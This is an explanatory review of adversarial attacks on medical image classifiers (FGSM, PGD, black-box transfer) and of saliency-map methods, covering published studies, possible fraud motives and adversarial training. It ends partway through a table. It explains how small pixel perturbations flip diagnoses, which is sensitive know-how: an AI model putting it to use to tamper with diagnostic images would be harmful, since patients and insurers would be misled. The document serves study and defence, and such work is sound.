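# Adversarial robustness and clinical interpretability of medical image classifiers

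## What do robustness and interpretability mean for a medical image classifier?

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a medical image, such as an X-ray, to a category, such as "fractured" or "not fractured". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations on the image. Training adjusts the constants in those operations using thousands of labelled images. Radiologists already use AI programs to help read mammograms, find nodules in the lungs and flag bleeding inside the skull, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Aktas.

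Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone slightly alters the image to make it answer wrongly. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can find out what in the image the answer depends on. The usual aid is a saliency map, a heat map that scores how much each part of the image mattered. From 2019 on, several groups noticed that networks trained to resist such alterations had sparser and more readable saliency maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this work to Zhang and Zhu and to Etmann and colleagues. For medicine, the practical question is whether one kind of training can provide both properties, and how much accuracy would be lost.

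### From pixels to a probability

A classifier might have the single task of telling whether the wrist in an X-ray is fractured. A computer represents the X-ray as a grid of numbers, one per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, *Convolutional neural networks*, 2018). Dividing by 255 puts every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. We call the whole grid $x$. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, $x$ holds 50,176 numbers.

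A convolutional network, the type that Yamashita and colleagues describe, slides small grids of learned weights across the image. A typical grid is 3 by 3. At each position the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, a feature map, with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs, for instance a horizontal edge. Later layers repeat the operation on the feature maps, so the patterns become more complex. The last layer combines everything into a single number, the score or logit $s(x)$. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of fracture:

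$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(x)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2.2 gives 0.90. Some networks instead have one score per class. For example, the fracture networks in *Secure Diagnostics*, by Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), have one for fractured and one for healthy. With two scores, the probability depends only on the difference between them, so what follows still applies with little change.

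Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, the loss. With $y=1$ for a fractured wrist and $y=0$ for a healthy one, the usual choice is

$$L = -y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

For a fractured wrist, a predicted fracture probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.15 gives a loss of 1.9. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

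The same calculus works with the weights held fixed and the pixels as the variables. For the loss above, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = (p-y)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

An attacker uses the left-hand side to decide which way to push each pixel. The simplest saliency map shows the size of the derivative on the right. The left-hand side and this derivative differ only by a factor that is the same for every pixel, so training that changes one will probably change the other.

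### What counts as a small change

An adversarial perturbation is an array $\delta$ of small changes, one per pixel, that someone computes so that the classifier answers wrongly on $x+\delta$. "Small" needs a definition, and the commonest one uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

ε is the perturbation budget. At ε = 4/255, a pixel with grey level 128 can take any value from 124 to 132. The norm does not limit how many pixels change, so all 50,176 can change at once. The norm is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for "a radiologist would not notice". Shifting the whole wrist two pixels to the left makes no difference to a radiologist, but it changes pixel values along every bone edge by far more than 4/255.

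Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a specified attack at a specified ε. The two can differ greatly. Najafi and colleagues tested an ordinary network that had a clean accuracy of 93.48% on 506 X-rays. Its robust accuracy was 0 under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss in repeated small steps, at ε = 4/255. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack, because a better attack may find perturbations that PGD missed.

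Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the pixel gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, or build a substitute network and hope that perturbations computed on it also work on the original. Real medical classifiers often fall between the two. *A generalizable large-scale foundation model for musculoskeletal radiographs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes SKELEX, a network trained on 1.2 million X-rays of bones and joints and adapted to twelve diagnostic tasks, including fracture detection. Its public web application returns fracture probabilities for any X-ray a user uploads, which is all the access a black-box attacker needs. The networks of Najafi and colleagues are more exposed. The team retrained only the last layer of publicly available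 networks, so anyone who downloads the same networks has nearly the whole classifier. Researchers mostly report white-box results, because a defence that depends on secret weights fails if the weights leak.

A deliberate perturbation can change a classifier's score far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels and every weight is either +0.005 or −0.005. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 4/255 typically changes the score by about 0.018, because the effects of the individual pixels nearly cancel. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move each pixel by the same amount in the direction that lowers the score, which reduces it by 3.9. The score of the fractured wrist then falls from 2.2 to −1.7 and its probability from 0.90 to 0.15. Real networks behave roughly like weighted sums over very small changes, so a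 classifier can pass every test with random noise and still have zero robust accuracy.

A third concern is distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use, which involves no attacker. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested it on X-rays from another, without changing the cut-off for a positive answer. The share of patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) whom the network flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The network was still fairly good at ranking patients with oedema above those without it, so much of the failure came from the cut-off. A new scanner or a new mix of patients can change pixel values by much more than 4/255, in a direction nobody has chosen, and robust accuracy does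 not measure resistance to such changes. Najafi and colleagues cite differences between hospitals and machines as motivation for their study, but measure robustness only with PGD.

### Five ways to compute a saliency map

**Gradient map.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from the weighted sum. If the score were one, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. Near a given image a network's score is approximately a weighted sum, with the derivatives as weights, so they defined the map as

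$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The computation takes a single backward pass through the network. A bright spot on the wrist marks a pixel where a slight change would have a comparatively large effect on the score.

A gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, which can differ from how much each pixel contributed to the score. This happens when the score levels off, which researchers call saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ as an example. If $x$ stands for how visible a fracture is, going from no fracture ($x=0$) to a plain one ($x=1$) raises the output by 0.993, but the derivative at $x=1$ is only 0.034. A fracture may therefore show up less on the gradient map as it becomes more visible in the image.

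**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. They start from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, fade in the real image step by step, and compute the gradient at each step:

$$IG_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example above, this gives 0.993, the full effect of the crack. The pixel scores always add up to $s(x)-s(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral.

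The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives half the credit, but with the baseline (1, 0), the second input receives all of it. Both answers are correct because they explain different comparisons. A black baseline seems a poor choice for bone X-rays. It makes the factor $x_i-x'_i$ equal to the pixel's brightness, and a fracture usually appears as a dark line through bright bone, so the formula tends to reduce the credit given to the pixels a surgeon would point to.

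**DeepLIFT.** This method, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also compares the image with a reference, but without a path. It runs the network on both, records the activation of every neuron each time, and then shares out the difference in the final score backwards through the layers. For a neuron with one input $u$ and output $v$, a ratio of differences, the multiplier, takes the place of the derivative:

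$$m = \frac{\Delta v}{\Delta u}, \qquad C_i = m_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad \sum_i C_i = \Delta s$$

Here $m_i$ is the multiplier from pixel $i$ to the score. The method computes it layer by layer, much as the chain rule computes a derivative. The whole procedure needs only one backward pass.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that ratios of finite differences do not in general obey the chain rule. Two networks that give identical scores for every possible wrist image can therefore have different DeepLIFT maps, and part of a map may reflect internal structure that has no effect on the diagnosis. DeepLIFT also needs its layer-by-layer procedure to distinguish between pixels. Najafi and colleagues print a formula that divides the whole change in the score by the change in one pixel and then multiplies by that same change, which would give every pixel an equal share. They computed their maps with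 Captum, a software library for such methods, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2016), work with the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The method averages the gradient of the score over all $Z$ positions of each feature map, uses the average as that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

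$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The result is a smooth blob when enlarged to the size of the X-ray. It is also coarse, because in many networks the last layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so a hairline crack shares one cell with a lot of healthy bone.

Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients causes a subtler problem. If a feature map has the value 1 at two positions, where the gradients are 3 and −1, the average gradient is 1. Grad-CAM therefore marks both positions equally, although activity at the second lowers the fracture score. Draelos and Carin propose multiplying each value by the gradient at its own position, which gives 3 and −1. The problem doesn't arise in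 networks that average each feature map and then apply one final layer, because the gradient is the same at every position in the map.

**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered part of the image and watched the output. For a patch $P$,

$$M_P = s(x)-s(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered})$$

Occlusion covers part of the image with a grey patch and reruns the network for each position of the patch. The method needs no gradients and is easy to explain to a clinician. But the training images contained no wrists with a grey square on them, so the score may drop because of the square itself rather than because the bone beneath it mattered. Occlusion can also miss findings when any one of them is enough for the highest score. If a wrist has a break in each of its two forearm bones and either break is enough, covering one doesn't change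 the score, and the map shows neither.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

When someone calls a classifier interpretable because of its saliency maps, the claim may concern any of three properties.

Clinical alignment is the degree to which the map marks the regions that a clinician considers diagnostic, as measured against expert markings. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5% of 520 chest findings, compared with 88.8% when other radiologists chose the point. Grad-CAM's averaging does no harm in this type of network, so the gap cannot easily be attributed to the method, although each cell of the network's last layer draws on a wide area of the image.

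Faithfulness is the extent to which the map shows what the classifier used. Experts cannot judge this by eye. The usual test removes the pixels with the highest scores in the map and checks whether the classifier's score falls as much as it should. Like occlusion, this produces images unlike any in the training set. Sarpong and Commey warn that comparing maps with expert markings confuses alignment with faithfulness, which is an easy mistake to make. *Demographic-aware fine-grained visual recognition of pediatric wrist pathologies* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM maps of children's wrists often covered the relevant anatomy but were sometimes diffuse. It interprets the diffuse maps as a sign of imperfect localisation and occasional reliance on cues unrelated to disease. The inference about unrelated cues holds only if the maps were faithful.

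Map stability is how little the map changes when the image or the output barely changes. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) separates input-side from output-side stability and reports that training against perturbations can improve input-side stability but harm output-side stability. A simple measure is the correlation between the maps before and after a perturbation, which *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) applies to medical classifiers under a one-step attack. A low correlation under attack does not necessarily mean the map is unfaithful, because a faithful map should change if the attack has changed what the classifier relies on.

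An invented case shows that accuracy, robustness and interpretability don't guarantee one another. Suppose an emergency department puts a small metal marker in the corner of its X-rays, and most of the fractured wrists in the training data came from that department. The classifier has learned to rely on the marker and the edge of the exposed area, and hardly at all on bone. It correctly labels a wrist with a crack near the thumb as fractured.

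- One map lights up the crack. It is well aligned and unfaithful. After someone saves the image again with a trace of noise, the heat jumps to a healthy bone, so the map is unstable as well.
- Another lights up the marker. It is faithful and badly aligned. The trace of noise happens to shift the classifier's reliance from the marker to the exposure edge, and the map follows, so it too is unstable.
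- A third method paints the same blob in the middle of every image. Its map is perfectly stable, and worthless.

For patient safety, the map of the marker is the most valuable of these because it exposes the fault. The map of the crack is the most dangerous because, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes, a clinician cannot tell an unfaithful map like this from a faithful one by looking.

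Robustness and interpretability are related because both bear on whether the classifier relies on the anatomy a clinician would use. A perturbation of 4/255 leaves a visible fracture visible. If it changes the classifier's answer from "fractured" to "not fractured", the classifier must have relied at least partly on patterns too faint for a radiologist to use. A faithful saliency map should then show heat scattered away from the break. Training that removes the dependence on faint patterns should raise robust accuracy and move the heat towards structures that people can see. Najafi and colleagues make the stronger assumption that robust models learn the features relevant to humans. The metal marker is a counterexample. It is so large and bright that no change of 4/255 can hide it, so a classifier that relied only on the marker could have excellent robust accuracy without using the bone.

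## How can an invisible change to an image alter the diagnosis?

In the wrist example above, tiny changes to many pixels added up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that this cumulative effect is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable to such changes. Researchers had previously attributed the vulnerability mostly to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

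### The worst change to a weighted sum

Let the score be a weighted sum of the $n$ pixels plus a constant:

$$s(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Since no pixel may move by more than ε, pixel $i$ can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$. It does so when the attacker darkens it by ε if its weight is positive, and brightens it by ε if its weight is negative. Each pixel has its own budget, so the attacker can make the best choice for all of them together:

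$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i w_i\delta_i=-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=-\varepsilon\, n\, m$$

Here $m$ is the mean absolute weight. (Pixels that are already fully black or white can move only one way, which reduces the total somewhat.)

The weights of 0.005 in the wrist example made the attack look easy, but it can also work with smaller weights. With a mean absolute weight of 0.001, a 224 by 224 image and ε = 4/255, the attack lowers the score by 50,176 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 0.79. A wrist with a score of 0.40 drops to −0.39, which lowers the probability of fracture from 60% to 40% and changes the answer from "fractured" to "not fractured". A wrist with a score of 2.2 would only fall to 1.4, which is still an 80% probability of fracture, so borderline cases are the easiest to flip.

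Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0035, which is 224 times smaller than the attacker's. To shift the score by 0.40, random noise would typically have to move every pixel by more than the whole range from black to white. Training a network on random noise also gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on images with random noise of ±ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network.

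The formula implies that larger images are easier to attack if the mean weight stays the same as $n$ grows, but the mean weight may shrink. If a score is the average brightness of a patch, its weights add up to 1 however many pixels the patch has, so the worst change is ε, about 0.016. A score that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour is far more vulnerable. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are nearly equal, so training can put large weights on their differences without making the score vary wildly on real images. An attacker can then change the score by raising one pixel and lowering the next. In practice, networks can even be more resistant on images with more pixels. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (Deem, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that networks for brain MRI generally held up worse on scans shrunk from 512 by 512 pixels to 160 by 160, even though the attacker had only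 a tenth as many pixels to change.

### From one step to many

For a neural network, the gradient at a given image can stand in for the weights, as it does in a gradient map. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to build the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

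For a fractured wrist, the factor $p-y$ in the gradient of the loss is negative, so the attack shifts each pixel against the sign of its effect on the score, as in the derivation above. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. If the score is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels, no perturbation within ε lowers it more.

For a real network, one step is only an approximation. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces. Within a small region around an image, the score is exactly a weighted sum, but the weights change at the region's border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more borders than a random one. It concludes that the linear explanation is false, which seems too strong. The result refutes the assumption that one set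 of weights applies to the whole step, but many small aligned pushes can still add up to a large shift as long as the weights don't change so much along the way that the pushes start to cancel. The result also shows that the best direction at the start may no longer be the best halfway.

PGD therefore recomputes the direction as it goes. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

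$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is a step size smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any pixel that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted value. Take a pixel with grey level 128, a budget of 4 levels and steps of 1 level. It may start at 130, climb to 131 and 132, and stay there while the gradient keeps pushing it up. If the changes to other pixels then reverse the sign of its gradient, it comes back down. FGSM would have left it at 132. The basic iterative method (BIM) works in the same way but starts from the unaltered image.

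The extra steps can make an attack much more effective. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked a melanoma classifier with a budget of 1/255. The classifier still classified 30% of the photographs correctly after FGSM, but only 0.4% after twenty steps of PGD.

### Measured effects on medical classifiers

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, one of the first medical tests, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) trained two large networks to tell chest X-rays with any disease from those with none, and ran ten attacks on 200 test images. The networks were only 70% and 73% accurate before the attacks, and all five gradient-based attacks cut this to 1% or less. These attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the answer, with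 no fixed ε, so an accuracy near zero was almost guaranteed. The more informative finding is that the successful perturbations were hard to see. Changing a single pixel never fooled the networks. Random noise fooled them on many images, but mostly at strengths obvious to the naked eye, as the arithmetic above suggests.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, fixed the budget at 0.02, or about five grey levels. They attacked classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, and the classifiers then got every answer wrong, with an average confidence of 100%. Ma and colleagues repeated the three tasks with a fifth of that budget. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, studied networks that judged whether a lesion was malignant.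 Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, used a one-step attack on a network that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal.

| Study | Images | Attack and ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, 2018 | Retina | PGD, 0.02 | 91.0% | 0% |
| | Chest X-ray | PGD, 0.02 | 94.9% | 0% |
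| | Skin | PGD, 0.02 | 87.6% | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues, 2019 | Retina | PGD, 1/255 | 91.0% | 0% |
| | Chest X-ray | PGD, 1/255 | 94.0% | 0% |
| | Skin | PGD, 1/255 | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| Joel and colleagues, 2023 | Lung CT | PGD, 0.004 | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| | Mammogram | PGD, 0.004 | 76.4% | 23.9% |
| | Brain MRI | PGD, 0.004 | 92.4% | 7.65% |
| Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026 | Chest X-ray | One step, 0.021 | 89.3% | 62.0% |

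In each row of the cancer figures, the two accuracies add up to about 100%. Since each task had only two possible answers, the attack seems to have reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, which became right. It probably pushed each network away from its own answer instead of the true one. If the attack had targeted the true answer, accuracy would presumably have fallen to near zero, so these networks are less robust than the table suggests.

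The 62% accuracy that Gabriel and Yusuf report also overstates the network's robustness. When they doubled ε to 0.043, accuracy on the same 150 images rose to 64%. A larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a well-built attack can never do worse with it. The single step evidently overshot on some images. Even so, the network classified 13 of the 50 patients with COVID-19 as having another pneumonia.

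*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) examined nonrobust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. It tested classifiers with AutoAttack, a strong, standard set of four attacks, at ε = 4/255. Classifiers that relied on nonrobust features fell to 0% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) across the datasets, while networks trained to resist perturbations kept between 57% and 74%.

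### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical image classifiers are easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. Strong attacks on their medical classifiers needed pixel changes of less than 1/255 of the intensity range, whereas attacks on photograph classifiers often needed more than 8/255. The comparison isn't fair, because the photograph figure comes from another paper's targeted attacks, in which the attacker has to produce one particular wrong label out of many. Any error is enough in the medical tasks, which have two classes.

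Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference, if there is one. The first is texture. The gradient maps of some medical images were bright over much larger areas than those of photographs, which gives small changes more places to act. They call this explanation partial because photographs can be richly textured too. They prefer the second explanation, that the networks are too large for the job. All their classifiers used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network designed for large collections of everyday photographs, for tasks that seem to need only simple patterns. When they moved an image by up to 8/255 in each of two adversarial directions, the loss rose steeply around medical images and stayed nearly flat around photographs. But they never tried a smaller network, so the link to size was a conjecture.

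Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested it. They compared a plain network of five convolutional layers with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT, which uses light to take cross-sections of the retina). They trained each network ten times per dataset on different random splits. On unaltered images all of them scored between 95% and 97.5%. Under PGD they came apart (ε here is apparently in grey levels, so 1 means 1/255):

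| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | Retinal OCT, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

The team chose the budgets that gave the widest gap between the best and worst networks, so the gap would be smaller at other budgets. Even so, a difference of 88 percentage points on chest X-rays needs explaining.

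It is less clear that size explains this. From 20 layers up, the ResNets show no consistent order. The five-layer network is shallow but not especially small. It uses 7 by 7 filters, starting with 32 and doubling the number at each layer, which gives it about 8.5 million weights, probably more than the eight-layer ResNet has. The experiment changes depth, filter size and the way the network shrinks the image after every layer all at once, so any of them could be responsible. Deem and colleagues found the opposite pattern with brain scans. The network that best resisted FGSM at ε = 0.03 had 152 layers, with many parallel paths in each, although it too lost about 22% of its accuracy on full-sized scans.

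Training against perturbations also changed the ranking of the networks. On OCT at ε = 4, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 68% and ResNet-8 only 47%, while ResNet-8 stayed ahead on chest X-rays. Rodriguez and colleagues advise hospitals that lack the resources for a defence to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough. This requires little, but their evidence supports the particular five-layer design much more strongly than small networks in general.

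Their saliency maps bear on whether robustness and interpretability go together. In the published examples, the five-layer network's maps concentrate on the diseased region, while those of the standard ResNet-50 scatter over areas with no diagnostic value. Ma and colleagues also found, using Grad-CAM, that the highlighted area moved from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image after an attack. Both observations come from inspecting a few images, without measuring how well the maps matched expert markings.

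### Who would attack, and what would they need?

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) gives the most developed account of motives, and it concerns money. It starts from American health insurance, where doctors earn more when insurers approve more procedures. Fraud was already an industry of about $250 billion, and "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, was widespread. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier labels it suspicious. A dishonest dermatologist might first send in pictures of another patient's melanoma. If the insurer then checks that each picture belongs to the right patient, the dermatologist's natural next move is to perturb the patient's own picture, which leaves every identifying detail in place. Borderline moles suit this fraud because a human reviewer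 will struggle to prove that the classifier was wrong, and because the smallest shift in the score is enough to change the result.

Others have motives too. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) imagine an insurer that perturbs images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for surgery. A drug company could perturb the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm reports shrinking tumours. Some attackers might mean well, such as the doctor in the 2019 article who words a patient's record so that an algorithm will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs. Slee (2019) takes up this point in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, arguing that adversarial examples are surprisingly similar to workarounds that fix a system's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations may do more harm than good.

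In 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care. They argued that people would have incentives to attack, but this depends on insurers or regulators letting a classifier decide. An attacker gains much less by changing the classifier's answer when a radiologist reads the same image and makes the final decision.

An attacker needs access to the image between the camera and the classifier. A doctor who submits the file already has this access. An outsider would have to break in, and *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, lists compromised scanners, storage systems and networks as possible routes.

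The attacker also needs a gradient, which in a black-box attack usually comes from a substitute network. How well the perturbation works on the target depends on how similar the two networks are. Finlayson and colleagues used a substitute with the same architecture and cut accuracy to 0.01% on retinal images, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. When Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues transferred gradient attacks between two different architectures, accuracy fell only from a little over 70% to between 43% and 59%. Many medical classifiers, including those of Najafi and colleagues, are adapted from the same few public networks, so a similar substitute is easy to find. The perturbation may also be reusable. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single perturbation, computed on one large network for tissue images, that also lowers the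 accuracy of other networks.

Hospitals can use some countermeasures that don't require changing the classifier. The 2019 article proposes that the imaging device store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, at capture. Any later change to a pixel would produce a mismatch. This check would miss a sticker on the camera lens, and the 2018 paper found that visible adversarial patches cut accuracy to below 10% even when made without access to the classifier's weights.

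Another option is to detect attacked images. Ma and colleagues separated attacked from clean images almost perfectly using the network's internal activations. Joel and colleagues trained a detector that recognised PGD images with 100% accuracy on CT and mammograms and 90% on MRI at ε = 0.004, though smaller perturbations were harder to detect. In both studies, the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could compute a perturbation to fool both.

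### Why test the worst case when nobody is attacking?

Goodfellow and colleagues give a reason unrelated to crime. An ordinary image file stores 256 grey levels and discards anything finer, so a classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than one level. Ma and colleagues tried PGD at 0.3/255, and the accuracy of their chest X-ray classifier fell from 94% to 0.6%. Rounding to 256 levels would erase a change that small, so nobody could deliver this attack in an ordinary file. But it shows that the classifier's answer depends on differences too small for the file to store.

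A worst-case test also covers accidental changes. If no perturbation within ε can alter an answer, then noise, compression or scanner drift within ε can't alter it either. Such changes are rarely as harmless as random, independent changes to each pixel. In the weighted-sum example, if a new scanner's sharpening filter moved 52.5% of the pixels in the harmful direction and 47.5% in the other, the score would shift by 5% of the worst case, or 0.04, which is eleven times the effect of random noise.

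The worst case should not be treated as a forecast. In a 2019 article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues put the probability of adversarial noise arising by chance at near zero. Gabriel and Yusuf infer that clinical systems may already be at risk because scanner calibration and image compression cause changes of about the same size as their attack. Those changes may match the attack in size, but they differ in direction, which accounts for the factor of 224.

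Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, would rather measure what usually happens. Their probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes, drawn from some realistic distribution, after which the answer is still right:

$$R(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's answer. They tested two standard networks on images of bowel tissue. An 18-layer ResNet with 90.7% clean accuracy scored only 40.2% under motion blur and 62.8% under one direction of brightness change. These are failures a hospital could meet on any working day. Like a change of scanner, they can exceed the pixel budget, so a worst-case test at 4/255 could easily miss them. Pixel budgets exclude other plausible variation as well, which is why *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) attacks classifiers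 through an image generator instead. For predicting errors in routine use, Zhang and colleagues have the better measure. The worst case is more useful for finding out whether a classifier depends on patterns that no clinician could see.

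## Why does training against perturbations change the saliency map?

Adversarial training builds the worst case into training itself. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the $N$ training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made every image as hard as the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_j\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x_j+\delta_j,\,y_j)$$

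Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. For each batch of wrist X-rays, the program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image. It then freezes the perturbed images, computes how the loss on them changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step to lower it. For the borderline wrist, the attack lowers the score from 0.40 to −0.39 and raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.91, and the weight update is chosen to reduce the higher loss. The program then discards the perturbations, because they were computed for weights that have since changed. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

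### The penalty on the gradient

The objective contains no term for saliency maps. The connection appears when we approximate the loss near an image by a weighted sum:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

The best perturbation of a weighted sum is the FGSM step, so the inner maximum is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| = L(x)+\varepsilon\,|p-y|\sum_i M_i$$

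The middle expression is the ordinary loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). The last step applies the chain rule as before, and $M_i$ is the gradient map. So, to first order, adversarial training penalizes the total brightness of the gradient map, and does so more heavily on images where the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

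A network can't become more robust just by scaling its weights down. If the score is a weighted sum, halving every weight halves the amount an attack can shift the score, but it also halves the margin, the distance by which the score is on the right side of zero. Robustness therefore depends on the size of the margin relative to the total weight.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and a classifier can use 101 pixels. One pixel has a signal of 0.5, meaning that its value is typically 0.5 away from the midpoint between the two classes, on the correct side. The other hundred pixels have a signal of 0.05 each. Model A puts a weight of 1 on the strong pixel. Model B puts a weight of 0.1 on each weak pixel. A third model weights all the pixels in proportion to their signals.

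| Model | Clean margin | Sum of absolute weights | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one strong pixel | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B: a hundred weak pixels | 0.5 | 10 | −0.5 |
| All 101 pixels | 0.5 | 5.5 | −0.05 |

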